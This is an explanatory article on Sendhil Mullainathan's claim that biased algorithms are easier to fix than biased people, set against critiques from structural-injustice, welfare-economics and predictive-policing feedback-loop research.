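# Criticisms of Sendhil Mullainathan's optimism about debiasing algorithms, and his replies

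## Mullainathan's case that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people

Sendhil Mullainathan is an economist who holds a joint professorship in economics and computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to his MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab profile. He was teaching at the University of Chicago when the New York Times published his column *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, whose title states its thesis, on December 6, 2019.

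Hospitals, courts, lenders and employers in the United States use algorithms to score people on, for example, their need for extra medical care, their likelihood of skipping a court date or their suitability for a job interview. Algorithmic bias is a systematic and wrongful difference in how an algorithm treats or scores groups of people. Mullainathan accepts that it exists and does harm, and he helped document one of the best-known cases. But he argues that discrimination by an algorithm is easier to discover, and then to correct, than discrimination by a person. Critics respond that a corrected algorithm leaves unjust institutions in place, that bias returns through the data and the people who use the scores, and that outsiders can seldom inspect a company's algorithm or make the company change it.

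The column rests on a contrast between two studies, published fifteen years apart, that Mullainathan coauthored.

### The résumé experiment

An audit systematically tests whether a decision-maker, human or algorithmic, treats groups differently. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan audited employers in Boston and Chicago. Between July 2001 and May 2002, they sent fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 Sunday newspaper ads for sales, clerical, administrative and customer-service jobs. Most ads got four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, the researchers randomly gave one résumé a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker, and the other a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones. They picked the names from Massachusetts birth records, then checked with people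 on the street in Chicago that the names conveyed the intended race.

Among 4,870 résumés, 9.65% of those with white names received callbacks, compared with 6.45% of those with Black names. A white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight extra years of experience. Stronger résumés widened the gap, raising the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for white names but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for Black names. Because the experiment assigned names to résumés at random, the names must account for the difference. The experiment could not measure job offers or wages, and it tested reactions to particular names, which many Black applicants do not have.

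The study also could not identify which employers had discriminated. Employers behind 1,103 of the ads called nobody. Employers favored the white applicants in 111 cases and the Black applicants in 46, and the most common form of favoring was to call back only one of the four applicants, a white one. An employer who ignored names would sometimes do this by chance. The pattern across all the ads is very hard to attribute to chance, but there is almost no evidence against any one firm.

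In their 2019 law paper *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Mullainathan, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, the economist Jens Ludwig and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the résumé experiment to show why this matters in court. Such evidence is statistical, but a plaintiff normally has to show that a particular decision was discriminatory. They cite *McCleskey v. Kemp*, the 1987 case in which the US Supreme Court held that statistics about race and capital punishment in Georgia were not enough to overturn a death sentence.

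### The health-risk algorithm

The other study appeared in *Science* six weeks before the column. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers, Christine Vogeli and Mullainathan examined a commercial algorithm that health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and similar help. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

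The researchers had risk scores, the data used to calculate them, and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. A score at or above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the program. If a score was above the 55th percentile, the patient's doctor got a prompt to consider the program.

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical spending the following year. Spending was the label, the recorded variable that developers train an algorithm to predict. It was also a proxy, a measured variable that stands in for the real target, which here was the need for care. Spending seems a reasonable proxy because sicker people cost more on average, but among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than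 white patients. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes: difficulty with transport, jobs and child care that leave no time for appointments, distrust of the medical system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. The resulting error is called label bias, which arises when the label departs from the intended goal by different amounts for different groups.

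In a hypothetical example, three patients are considered for two places in the program. Patients A and B each have four chronic illnesses, and patient C has three. A lives near a clinic, sees specialists, and will cost $12,000 next year. B cannot get time off work, skips appointments, and will cost $7,000. C will cost $9,000. An algorithm that predicts cost perfectly ranks the patients A, C, B and leaves B out, although B is sicker than C. The error comes from the developer's choice to predict cost, since the predictions themselves are accurate. If the developer keeps the same patients and inputs but trains the algorithm to predict the number of active illnesses, A and B get the places, provided B's illnesses are on record.

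The real data show the same pattern. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the algorithm was fair when judged by cost, the label it predicted. But the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, 26.3% more than the 3.8 for white patients, and at equal scores they also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anemia. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a correction, replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

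They also trained three algorithms of their own, identical except for the label, and looked at the top 3% of patients by score.

| Label | Share of all costs found in the top group | Share of active chronic conditions found in the top group | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
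| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could defend any of these labels, and their overall accuracy differs only modestly, but the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group nearly doubles from one label to another.

Doctors had the final say on many enrollments but corrected little of this bias. The patients actually enrolled were 19.2% Black. Picking at random among people with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant in the study's own test. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%.

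After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the developer, expecting little. The company repeated the work on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and likewise found that, at equal scores, Black patients had more active chronic conditions than white patients, an excess of 48,772. Together they tried a new label, an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758. This trial used stored data and measured how well scores tracked illness, not whether patients received better care. In 2019 the corrected version was still planned for a future release. Obermeyer and colleagues concede that other developers might be less cooperative.

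### Why he expects algorithms to be easier

Mullainathan draws the general argument from these two experiences, both in the column and in an earlier conference talk, *Discrimination by Algorithm and People* (Mullainathan, 2019). He gave the talk that March, while the health study was still under review.

Mullainathan's case starts with the claim that algorithms are easier to question than people. To learn how hiring managers treat Black applicants, he and Bertrand had to invent applicants, rent phone lines and wait months for calls. Asking a manager what she would have done if Brendan had been called Jamal is useless, because she may lie and may well not know. With an algorithm, a researcher can change the input and read the output. In the column, he says the health study was equivalent to asking "what would you do with this patient?" hundreds of thousands of times.

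That description is a little too simple for his own example. Race was not among the algorithm's inputs, so the résumé trick of changing only a patient's race from white to Black would have shown no difference. The bias emerged from a comparison of the scores with medical records that the hospital held and the algorithm did not use. The algorithm was easy to query, but checking its answers required this second source of data. Getting access was also lucky, and in the talk he called it "very rare" to study such an algorithm from the inside.

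Mullainathan also told the conference that "you cannot build an algorithm without writing down your label," whereas nobody has a written record of what a hiring manager is trying to maximize. His example was a résumé-screening tool that Amazon built and then scrapped because it favored men. From news reports, he inferred that the tool predicted which résumés Amazon's own staff would have liked, and such a tool will reproduce any prejudice the staff had. He more or less admitted that he was guessing about the label, but his argument does not depend much on Amazon. He concluded that a company that deletes this kind of biased algorithm goes back to relying on the biased people it learned from, and loses the evidence of their bias.

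Finally, developers can repair a biased algorithm with one update that reaches every hospital running it. No one can update a few thousand hiring managers this way, and Mullainathan says training against implicit bias has a modest effect at best. He also considers why a developer might choose cost as the label. The reason might be that insurers and hospitals care about money, or that everyone in health policy uses "health" and "spending" interchangeably without noticing. If the reason were money, showing the company its error would change nothing. The developer's quick cooperation persuaded him that this case was mostly a misunderstanding.

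The two cases differ in more than whether a person or a machine made the decisions. The résumé experiment covered more than a thousand separate job openings, while the health study covered a single product from a single company, which would have been easier to fix even if a committee had produced its scores. Bertrand and Mullainathan also did not test any remedy on employers. The contrast makes Mullainathan's claim plausible and explains why it might hold, but it does not measure how much easier algorithms are to fix in general.

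### The legal version

Kleinberg and colleagues had already worked the same idea into a proposal about discrimination law, in a draft dated February 2019, ten months before the column. They deal with screening decisions, where someone picks people from a pool by predicting an outcome, and they insist that two algorithms are involved. The "screener" gives each applicant a score, and the "trainer" produces the screener from past data. Once people have decided what the trainer should predict, which inputs it may use and which past cases it learns from, the screener follows more or less mechanically. So a court or regulator should focus on those human choices rather than on reading code.

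An appendix puts this as an equation. Let f be an applicant's true productivity and g the outcome that the designer chooses to predict. Let r be the limited set of facts the designer records about each applicant, h a rule that turns those facts into a score, and t the version of that rule actually estimated from training data. For any quantity, D is its average in the advantaged group minus its average in the disadvantaged group. Then the gap in scores is

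D(t∘r) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h∘r) − D(g)] + [D(t∘r) − D(h∘r)]

The bracketed terms are the bias from the choice of outcome, the choice of inputs and the training procedure. The remainder, D(f), is a real difference between the groups, which Kleinberg and colleagues call structural disadvantage. In the invented example, A and B are equally sick, so D(f) is zero and the whole $5,000 gap between them comes from the choice of outcome.

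The equation is always true because the added terms cancel. It helps an investigator decide where to look, but it does not supply f, which the designer cannot observe. Without some better measure of the real goal, nobody can tell a badly chosen label from a true difference between groups. Obermeyer and colleagues had such a measure in the medical records, but an employer may have nothing comparable.

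Access to the algorithm would help a plaintiff in a disparate impact case. Under this US doctrine, a neutral rule can be unlawful if it burdens a protected group without adequate justification. With the algorithm, both sides can compute how large the burden is and what the employer would have to give up to reduce it. An investigator can rerun the training and see whether the firm's screener performs suspiciously worse than it should. A firm that says it chose punctuality as its label because it values punctuality has to reconcile that claim with years of its own performance reviews.

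Kleinberg and colleagues also concluded that hiding race from an algorithm can make its results less equal, which contradicts the usual legal approach. They simulated college admissions with national survey data, holding constant the share of admitted students who would go on to earn low grades. The admitted class was 7% Black when the algorithm could not use race and 19% Black when it could. High school records predicted college grades differently for Black students than for others, and the algorithm needed to know race to take that into account. The sample had only 469 Black students. Kleinberg and colleagues expected courts to be very uncomfortable with letting algorithms use race.

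### The limits he set

In the column, Mullainathan made his optimism conditional on "proper regulation", which he said the country did not have. He meant that data should be stored and that a well-funded agency with trained auditors should examine it. In the law paper, Kleinberg and colleagues warn that if firms can build algorithms without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. The column's title therefore describes what the right institutions would make possible. In 2019 only the health study, which had unusual access and a willing developer, showed it happening.

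He also wrote that better algorithms "won't resolve the deep, structural bias" in American society, and that society's biases are no easier to fix than people's. Structural bias here means disadvantage that institutions and history produce and that persists even if no single decision is biased. For example, even if a new label moves patient B up the list, B still cannot get time off to see a doctor. In the law paper, this limit is D(f), the part of the gap that remains after every correction to the algorithm. The sociologist Ruha Benjamin had pressed the subject in a commentary that Science printed alongside the health study, but he does not mention it in the column.

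## The objection that fixing an algorithm leaves structural injustice in place

Axios described the column's reception in *A tug-of-war over biased AI* on December 14, 2019, eight days after the column appeared. It presented the column as the standard argument of "bias-fixers", who think better mathematics can rid AI systems of prejudice. Yann LeCun, Facebook's head of AI, tweeted his approval. The opposing "bias-blockers" want to keep AI out of some high-stakes decisions altogether. Abeba Birhane of University College Dublin, speaking at a major AI conference that week, said developers should ask whether a tool is "even necessary in the first place." One of her examples was an algorithm that supposedly determined people's sexuality from photographs of their faces, which would not be a good thing to build even if it were equally accurate for every race.

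Axios quoted the headline and thesis of Mullainathan's column but not his concession that better algorithms leave structural bias in place. He and his critics agree on more than the Axios article suggested. They disagree about how much a corrected algorithm is worth if the surrounding injustice remains, and about whether correcting it helps or hinders larger reforms. Many of the critics work in critical algorithm studies, which examines the power, history and institutions behind algorithms.

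### The institutions that produce the data

Ruha Benjamin's 2019 commentary, *Assessing risk, automating racism*, predates the column and responds only to the health-risk study. Benjamin praised the researchers for finding the exact source of the bias but objected to how they described it. She wrote that Black patients do not so much "cost less" as they are "valued less". The study mentioned patients' lack of trust in medicine, but she blamed medicine's lack of trustworthiness.

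Saying that Black patients cost less suggests that the developer picked a poor label and can fix the problem by picking another. But if hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients because they value them less, changing the label leaves the cause in place. Benjamin imagines a modern tool that predicts cost being used to score Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman who went to Johns Hopkins Hospital with cancer in 1951. The tool underestimates her needs, the hospital sends her home, and she dies. The real Lacks was treated in a segregated ward and also died. Benjamin fears that talk of biased algorithms will hide the continuity between that segregated care and the harm done with modern tools, and she wants researchers to build tools that evaluate how institutions produce risk.

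Benjamin and the researchers mostly agree on the facts. The researchers had listed doctors' treatment of Black patients among the possible causes of the spending gap, though their data could not show how much each cause contributed. But the new label would not narrow the gap for anyone outside the care program. Still, the study's comparison of spending on equally sick patients already provides the kind of evidence about institutions that Benjamin asks for.

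Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, describes a case where a fair decision might do harm. Mandy, a low-paid single mother, faces eviction because a technology company has driven up rents in her city. Under public pressure, the company offers low-interest loans and has an algorithm allocate them by a recognized fairness standard. Mandy gets the maximum loan, but she still can't afford her rent and will probably struggle to repay the debt. Kasirzadeh draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who located this kind of injustice in social structures rather than in single decisions. The example is invented, and a real loan might tide someone over, but testing the algorithm alone could not show whether a loan would help or harm the borrower.

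### A predictor that makes no mistakes

Ben Green of the University of Michigan criticizes Mullainathan's work directly in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), which repeatedly cites the law paper by Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein as an example of what Green calls formal fairness. Formal fairness means treating people alike if they are alike in the relevant respect at the moment of decision. Green prefers substantive fairness, which also takes into account how people came to differ and what the decision will do to them.

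Green's main example is the pretrial risk assessment, a score that predicts an outcome, such as a defendant's rearrest before trial, and guides an official's decision. He asks what would happen if the score were never wrong.

Suppose a court sees 1,000 defendants from each of two groups. If released, 300 people in group 1 and 200 in group 2 would commit a new crime. The algorithm identifies exactly those 500 people, and the judge jails them all. An auditor would find no errors to correct, yet 30% of group 1 waits in jail, compared with 20% of group 2.

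Green argues that such a court would punish Black communities for conditions that discrimination created, while appearing fair. He holds that oppression produced a real difference in risk, which biased policing does not fully explain. In the law paper's equation, every bias term would be zero and the whole ten-point gap would be D(f), the remaining structural disadvantage. Mullainathan's group therefore recognizes the same disadvantage as Green, but he objects that they treat it as outside the scope of fairness and the developer's responsibility.

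Real predictors make mistakes, and when they do, even formal standards of fairness conflict. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment, in a Florida county. It found that among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had labeled Black defendants high risk 1.9 times as often as white ones. Defenders of COMPAS answered that a high-risk label implied a similar probability of rearrest for both races.

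Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that the two standards in this dispute generally conflict. Calibration means that, for example, among people with a score of 30%, 30% of each group go on to have the outcome. Balance means that people who will have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and so do people who will not. Let b be the share of a group that has the outcome, x the average score of those who have it and y the average score of those who do not. Calibration makes the group's average score equal b, so bx + (1 − b)y = b. Balance requires the same x and y in both groups. Both standards can therefore be met only if b is the same in both groups or prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0). They can be nearly met only if one of those two cases is nearly true. The theorem applies to human judges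 as much as to algorithms, and it does not establish which condition to give up.

Green accepts the theorem and proposes to change the circumstances that make it matter. His "relational response" is to shrink the difference in b. He cites research finding that better access to education, welfare and affordable housing reduces crime, and he would also decriminalize some behavior. His "structural response" is to make a high score less damaging. Several jurisdictions have stopped seeking detention for people arrested for misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies, and saw no increase in recidivism. If the judge in the invented court jailed only one in ten of the people flagged and sent the rest to support programs, 30 people from group 1 and 20 from group 2 would wait in jail. The ratio between the groups would stay the same, but the difference would fall from 100 people to 10.

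This objection is stronger against bail algorithms than against Mullainathan's health example. In the health program, a high score brings extra care, and Green himself recommends responding to high risk with help. He also sees a possible role in reform for algorithms such as those that several states use to clear old criminal records.

### Whose goal does fairness serve?

The economist Maximilian Kasy reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* (Kasy, 2024) expands an argument he made with the computer scientist Rediet Abebe in 2021 that most definitions of fairness measure how far decision-makers depart from their own goals, and leave out the welfare of the people they decide about. Kasy imagines a company that promotes employees by predicted profit, using names from the résumé experiment. Its algorithm passes over Lakisha because she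 is likely to have children, and Jamal because he may have to care for elderly relatives. An economist then testifies that the system does not discriminate, since it maximizes profit as intended.

In Kasy's model, a worker contributes M to the firm and costs a wage w, and the firm wants to hire anyone whose expected M exceeds w. A common test for bias compares the average M of the people hired from each group. If one group's hires are more productive, the firm may have set that group a higher bar, which reduces its profit, so the test detects lost profit. Kasy also proves that as a firm's decisions approach the most profitable ones possible, those it would make if it knew every worker's productivity, differences between groups in error rates shrink toward zero. He therefore sees no deep moral dilemma in the 2016 theorem, because the competing fairness standards are rough approximations of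 the same goal and agree when the firm reaches it. In his view, the firm's goal can still conflict with everyone else's welfare.

Kasy would instead estimate how well off each person would be with and without the job, and give more weight to gains for people who are worse off. Suppose a job pays $50,000. One applicant would bring the firm $54,000 and already has an offer of $48,000 elsewhere. Another would bring the firm $52,000 and is unemployed. A profit-maximizing firm would hire the first, while a rule based on the applicants' welfare would almost certainly choose the second.

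Kasy's criticism only partly fits the health study, in which Obermeyer and colleagues judged the algorithm by how sick patients were rather than by the developer's target. But they took the program's aim of reaching the sickest patients as given, and did not estimate how much anyone would benefit from joining it. Kasy classes the case as one of a mismeasured goal. He still thinks bias is worth studying, as one of the mechanisms that make welfare unequal.

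### Democratic control and reparation

The philosophers Annette Zimmermann, Elena Di Rosa and Hochan Kim discuss who should choose an algorithm's goal in *Technology Can't Fix Algorithmic Injustice* (2020), a Boston Review essay. *Award-Winning Essay* (2020), which announces a prize for the essay from the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, quotes their demand for oversight by "all members of society" as well as by developers. They want the public involved before anyone deploys a system, to consider questions such as "Should we even use weak AI in this domain at all?", which appears in a passage Stephen Downes reproduced on his website. (Weak AI means systems built for particular tasks.) *Proceed with Caution*, by Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach, goes further and argues that relying on algorithms amid structural injustice is itself procedurally unjust if the algorithms are left to run on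 their own.

Public control would not necessarily help the people whom algorithms now harm. Voters and their representatives created much of the bail system that Green criticizes, and helping defendants is seldom popular.

In *The Injustice of Fairness*, Davis and Williams (2026) propose replacing fairness with "algorithmic reparation", which makes repair and redress the purpose of an algorithm. Green had already pointed out that an earlier proposal of this kind would give up the standard that a score should mean the same thing for every group, and that US antidiscrimination law would generally block this.

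Davis and Williams start from the premise that work on fairness has failed. *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust* (2024) similarly describes efforts to reform algorithms as important but "largely unsuccessful". That judgment is too sweeping if success means removing a measured error, as the health developer's trial largely did, but easier to defend if success means reducing differences in people's health.

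### The New York bail simulation

Mullainathan's closest replies predate most of these criticisms. In his March 2019 talk, he treated a biased algorithm as evidence against the process behind it. Finding the bias should therefore draw attention to the institution, the opposite of what Benjamin fears. He also ruled out some uses. He called parole a "terrible" case for an algorithm because the risk of reoffending is only a small part of what society should weigh. Bail suits an algorithm because the judge's legal task is to make a prediction and little else.

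He mainly argued that people should look at an algorithm's absolute effects before its relative ones. If an algorithm can empty much of a jail, the people in it benefit most. He said that 85% of those held at Rikers, New York City's main jail complex, were Black, Hispanic or from other minorities.

The numbers come from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018). The researchers trained an algorithm on past New York cases to predict which defendants would fail if released. They then simulated releasing defendants one by one, starting with those at lowest predicted risk. The study's main outcome was failure to appear in court, the risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law, though Mullainathan called the failures crime in the talk.

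Out of every 1,000 defendants, the judges released about 740 and jailed 260, and 113 of the 1,000 failed. If the algorithm also released 740, failures would fall by about a quarter. If it instead released people until failures reached 113, it would jail only about 156, 40% fewer than the judges did. Mullainathan described choosing a point within this range as a moral decision, which the algorithm cannot make.

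The 40% figure depends on releasing people whom judges had jailed, and nobody knows what those people would have done if released. The simulation infers it from released defendants with similar records. If judges noticed warning signs that aren't in the records, the true failure rate would be higher than the simulated one. The researchers could partly check for this because cases reach strict and lenient judges more or less by chance. Lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would have jailed, and those people's behavior is on record. The check is weaker for defendants whom almost every judge would jail.

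Later research supports the premise that judges' decisions could be improved. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This estimate does not show that a court would achieve the simulated gains, which were calculated as if judges followed the ranking exactly.

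The algorithm did not reduce racial disparity by itself. With the overall release rate held at the judges' level, judges detained 31% of Black defendants and the algorithm 32.4%. But when the researchers required equal release rates for every race, the gain from using the algorithm stayed about the same. Mullainathan attributes this to judges having jailed many minority defendants for no good reason.

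This is a substantive answer to Green, because a group's detention rate no longer has to follow its risk. But it works less well as predictions improve. In the invented court with perfect predictions, equal detention means jailing 250 people from each group. The judge would have to release 50 people from group 1 who will reoffend and jail 50 from group 2 who will not. Equality required little sacrifice in New York because the judges' decisions were so far from the best available. Mullainathan acknowledged that in other settings people would have to decide how much equality they want and what they would give up for it. Equal release rates may also require a different risk threshold for each race, which Green says would often violate US law.

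### How much risk could justify jail?

The simulation assumes that the existing failure rate is acceptable and calculates how few people a court could jail without exceeding it. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022), Stevenson and Mayson ask what degree of risk could justify jailing anyone before trial. The law permits detention when the government's interest in safety outweighs the defendant's interest in liberty. Stevenson and Mayson take this to mean that detention must prevent more harm than it causes, and that the harm to the defendant counts in full because courts may not punish people before conviction.

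To compare the harms, they asked survey respondents to choose between spending time in jail and being the victim of a crime. The median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. Answers were similar across race, gender and class, and among people who had experienced jail or crime.

By that measure, jailing someone for a month is justified only if it prevents about one serious assault. In a validation study of COMPAS, even people in the highest risk group had only a 2.5% chance of rearrest for a violent offense within a month. Mayson and Stevenson calculate in *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, an article for The Appeal, that jailing 200 such people for a month would prevent five violent crimes, and would therefore do 40 times as much harm as it averted.

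The survey covers hypothetical choices and leaves out the wider effects of both jail and crime. It also leaves out flight risk, so it cannot show whether the roughly 156 people still jailed in the New York example should be there. It does suggest that almost none of them should be jailed for dangerousness, however well an algorithm ranks them. A better algorithm might raise the 2.5% somewhat, but only an enormous increase would change this conclusion. The survey therefore supports Mullainathan's preference for using better predictions to release people, but undermines his use of the status quo as the starting point for how many to jail.

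Some of the disagreement between Mullainathan and his critics is factual. Green argues that adopting risk assessments makes preventive detention look legitimate and holds back alternatives, whereas Mullainathan expects algorithms to expose discrimination and reduce jailing. Comparing what courts and legislatures did after adopting such tools with what happened elsewhere would help settle this, but Green relies mostly on argument and earlier scholarship, and Mullainathan on a simulation. They may also be counting different crimes. Green cites research finding that detention prevents crime in the short term but makes defendants more likely to offend later, with no net effect on crime, and a simulation that stops at the trial date leaves out those later offenses.

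Other disagreements would remain however much data there was. Mullainathan asks whether a decision is better than the one a judge or doctor would otherwise have made. Kasy judges a decision by how the people affected end up, which is close to Mullainathan's own argument about who is in Rikers. Green and Benjamin want reform to change the institutions that make one group sicker or more likely to be arrested. They think an improvement within those institutions can be real and still fall well short of justice.

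## The objection that human bias returns through data, feedback loops and use

Other critics doubt that a corrected algorithm would stay corrected. An algorithm learns from decisions people made, so its training data carry their prejudices. Its decisions then shape the data for its next version, which creates a feedback loop. The judge or manager who receives a score may also follow it for some people and ignore it for others. If these critics are right, nobody can repair an algorithm separately from the people around it, and the benefit of Mullainathan's single update would fade.

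The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) applies the argument to hiring and policing. A tool trained on a company's past hires favors similar people, and once hired, they become part of the training data for the next version. The best-known demonstrations of such feedback loops come from policing.

### Predictive policing

Predictive policing software uses records of past crimes to suggest where police should patrol. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested an algorithm published by PredPol, a large American vendor, on drug crime in Oakland, California. The algorithm uses the type, place and time of past crimes, and no data on race.

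Lum and Isaac estimated drug crime without police data by combining a national health survey with a model of Oakland's population. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two areas with mostly poor and non-white residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them. The algorithm, if run for every day of 2011, would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at about the same rate.

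That result involves biased data but no loop. To study the loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and they fed the extra crimes back to the algorithm. Its predictions became increasingly concentrated on the places it had already targeted. The 20% was a guess, and The Markup (2021) pointed out that the study did not use PredPol's actual predictions. Lum's own summary, HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), also says that the comparison assumes drug users commit their offenses where they live.

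In an invented example of the feedback loop, two districts, East and West, have equal crime. The police department has ten patrols, each of which finds one crime a week in either district. Out of habit, the department starts with eight patrols in East and two in West.

1. Officers record eight crimes in East and two in West.
2. The software predicts that 80% of crime will happen in East.
3. The department sends eight patrols to East again, and they bring back the same figures.

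The error never shrinks, because the patrols that could have found West's crimes are in East. If the department instead sends all ten patrols to the predicted hot spot, East's share of all recorded crimes rises from 80% to 90% after one more week and 93% after two.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the loop as an urn in which each ball is a recorded crime and its color shows the district. Each day, a ball is drawn at random and the only officer goes to that ball's district. The ball is put back, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same color is added. When the two districts have equal crime rates, the long-run share of each color is random, with odds that depend only on the starting balls. If East starts with eight balls and the other district with two, East ends up with more than half of the patrols about 98%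 of the time.

A slight difference in crime makes the result more extreme. Let x be the share of visits that go to district A, and let p and q be the chances of finding a crime on a visit to A and to B. A's share of new records is then

xp / (xp + (1 − x)q)

The process can settle only where this equals x. Unless p and q are equal, that happens only at x = 0 or x = 1, and the district with more crime eventually gets every patrol, even if the difference is only 11% to 10%.

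Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop, because people call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. For the two parts of Oakland with the most recorded incidents, Ensign and colleagues calculated that the busier one should get 56.7% of patrols. If only the crimes that officers discover are counted, it gets 100%. If reported crimes count as much as discovered ones, their formula gives it about 60%.

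PredPol's defense also relied on this distinction. According to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, the company said it did not predict drug crimes because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. That makes the Oakland test a poor guide to what PredPol's customers saw. But when Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol's algorithm, it seemed prone to runaway feedback even when the data included many reported crimes. Reports can also be skewed, since people who distrust the police may call them less often.

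They propose that if a district gets 80% of the patrols, the department should randomly discard 80% of the crimes its officers discover there. On average, East then keeps 1.6 of its eight records and West 1.6 of its two, so the software receives equal figures. The department can do this without access to the vendor's code. In simulations of PredPol with this correction, the predictions were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct ratio.

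The correction assumes that officers find crime at the rate it happens. If they arrest people in East for conduct they ignore in West, East's records stay inflated after the filtering, and Ensign and colleagues accept that their solution might then fail. A software change can therefore correct for where officers go, much as Mullainathan would expect, but not for how they behave there.

### Labels and fixed objectives

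In his March 2019 talk, Mullainathan conceded that arrests "have human bias built into them" and that an algorithm might inherit it. But he thought a poor choice of label was the bigger problem. He compared this to baseball, where the rules define the strike zone as a rectangle but umpires' calls form a rounder shape. A machine trained on those calls instead of the rectangle would learn the umpires' errors.

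Mullainathan thought Amazon's abandoned hiring tool was like the machine trained on umpires' calls. The handbook chapter uses the same tool as an example of a feedback loop, and both accounts could be right. Staff decisions would have supplied the first labels, and the tool's choices would have influenced the next ones. Scrapping the tool stops that loop but, as Mullainathan pointed out, it doesn't stop the original bias. A better label, such as later job performance, is available only for people the company hired, and prejudiced managers may have written the performance reviews.

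An audience member asked what happens when the data keep changing. Mullainathan replied that most algorithms are retrained, but "the objective stays fixed" and is written down, so it is usually easy to store what an investigator needs. This is a good answer about record-keeping, but a fixed objective does not stop a feedback loop. In the two-district example, the objective is always to predict recorded crime, and the software meets it perfectly every week because its last prediction determined what officers would record. Still, an auditor who saw that the label was *recorded* crime would know where to start investigating.

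### When biased decisions produce a biased algorithm

Rambachan and Roth (2020) prove in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that an algorithm trained on biased decisions can reverse the bias instead of reproducing it. Mullainathan did not co-write the paper, though he has written with Rambachan.

Suppose police are searching pedestrians for contraband. In each racial group, half of pedestrians seem nervous and half seem calm. Among the nervous, 30% carry contraband, and among the calm, 10% do, so the true rate is 20% in both groups. Officers notice nervousness but don't record it. Out of prejudice, they search every Black pedestrian but only the nervous white ones. What an algorithm learns from their records depends on the label and on whom the data include.

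| What the algorithm predicts | Score for Black pedestrians | Score for white pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, using only people who were searched | 20% | 30% |
| An officer's decision to search | 100% | 50% |
| Contraband, counting everyone not searched as carrying none | 20% | 15% |

In the first row, police prejudice works in favor of Black pedestrians. Officers searched only the most suspicious white people, so the data exaggerate how often white people carry contraband. Rambachan and Roth call this "bias reversal". The second row resembles Mullainathan's account of the Amazon tool. The third is close to predictive policing, where an unpatrolled street adds no discovered crimes to the data.

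Bias reversal requires officers to act on something the data leave out and to record search results honestly. If they plant evidence on Black pedestrians or overlook it on white ones, the label itself is biased. Reversal is also not the same as fairness, since none of the rows gives both groups the correct 20%. But the result supports Mullainathan's emphasis on labels. *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, which he wrote with Rambachan, Kleinberg and others, argues that even someone who wants more equal outcomes should train on biased data, as long as the data contain some signal.

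### Prejudice that users don't intend

In later work, Mullainathan studies cases where a better label is hard to find. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023), which he coauthored, starts from psychological research showing that people discriminate more when they decide quickly. Social media companies train their algorithms on quick decisions, such as what people click on while scrolling, so the algorithms may pick up prejudices that users would reject if they stopped to think.

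The researchers first asked 981 people online to choose four movies from 42. Each movie came with a recommendation from a stranger, whose randomly assigned name signaled race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a countdown in milliseconds, while others had 15 minutes and were told that this was plenty. Hurried participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a movie if the recommender belonged to their own group, and unhurried participants were 1.4 points more likely. An algorithm trained on the hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than others, and one trained on the unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher.

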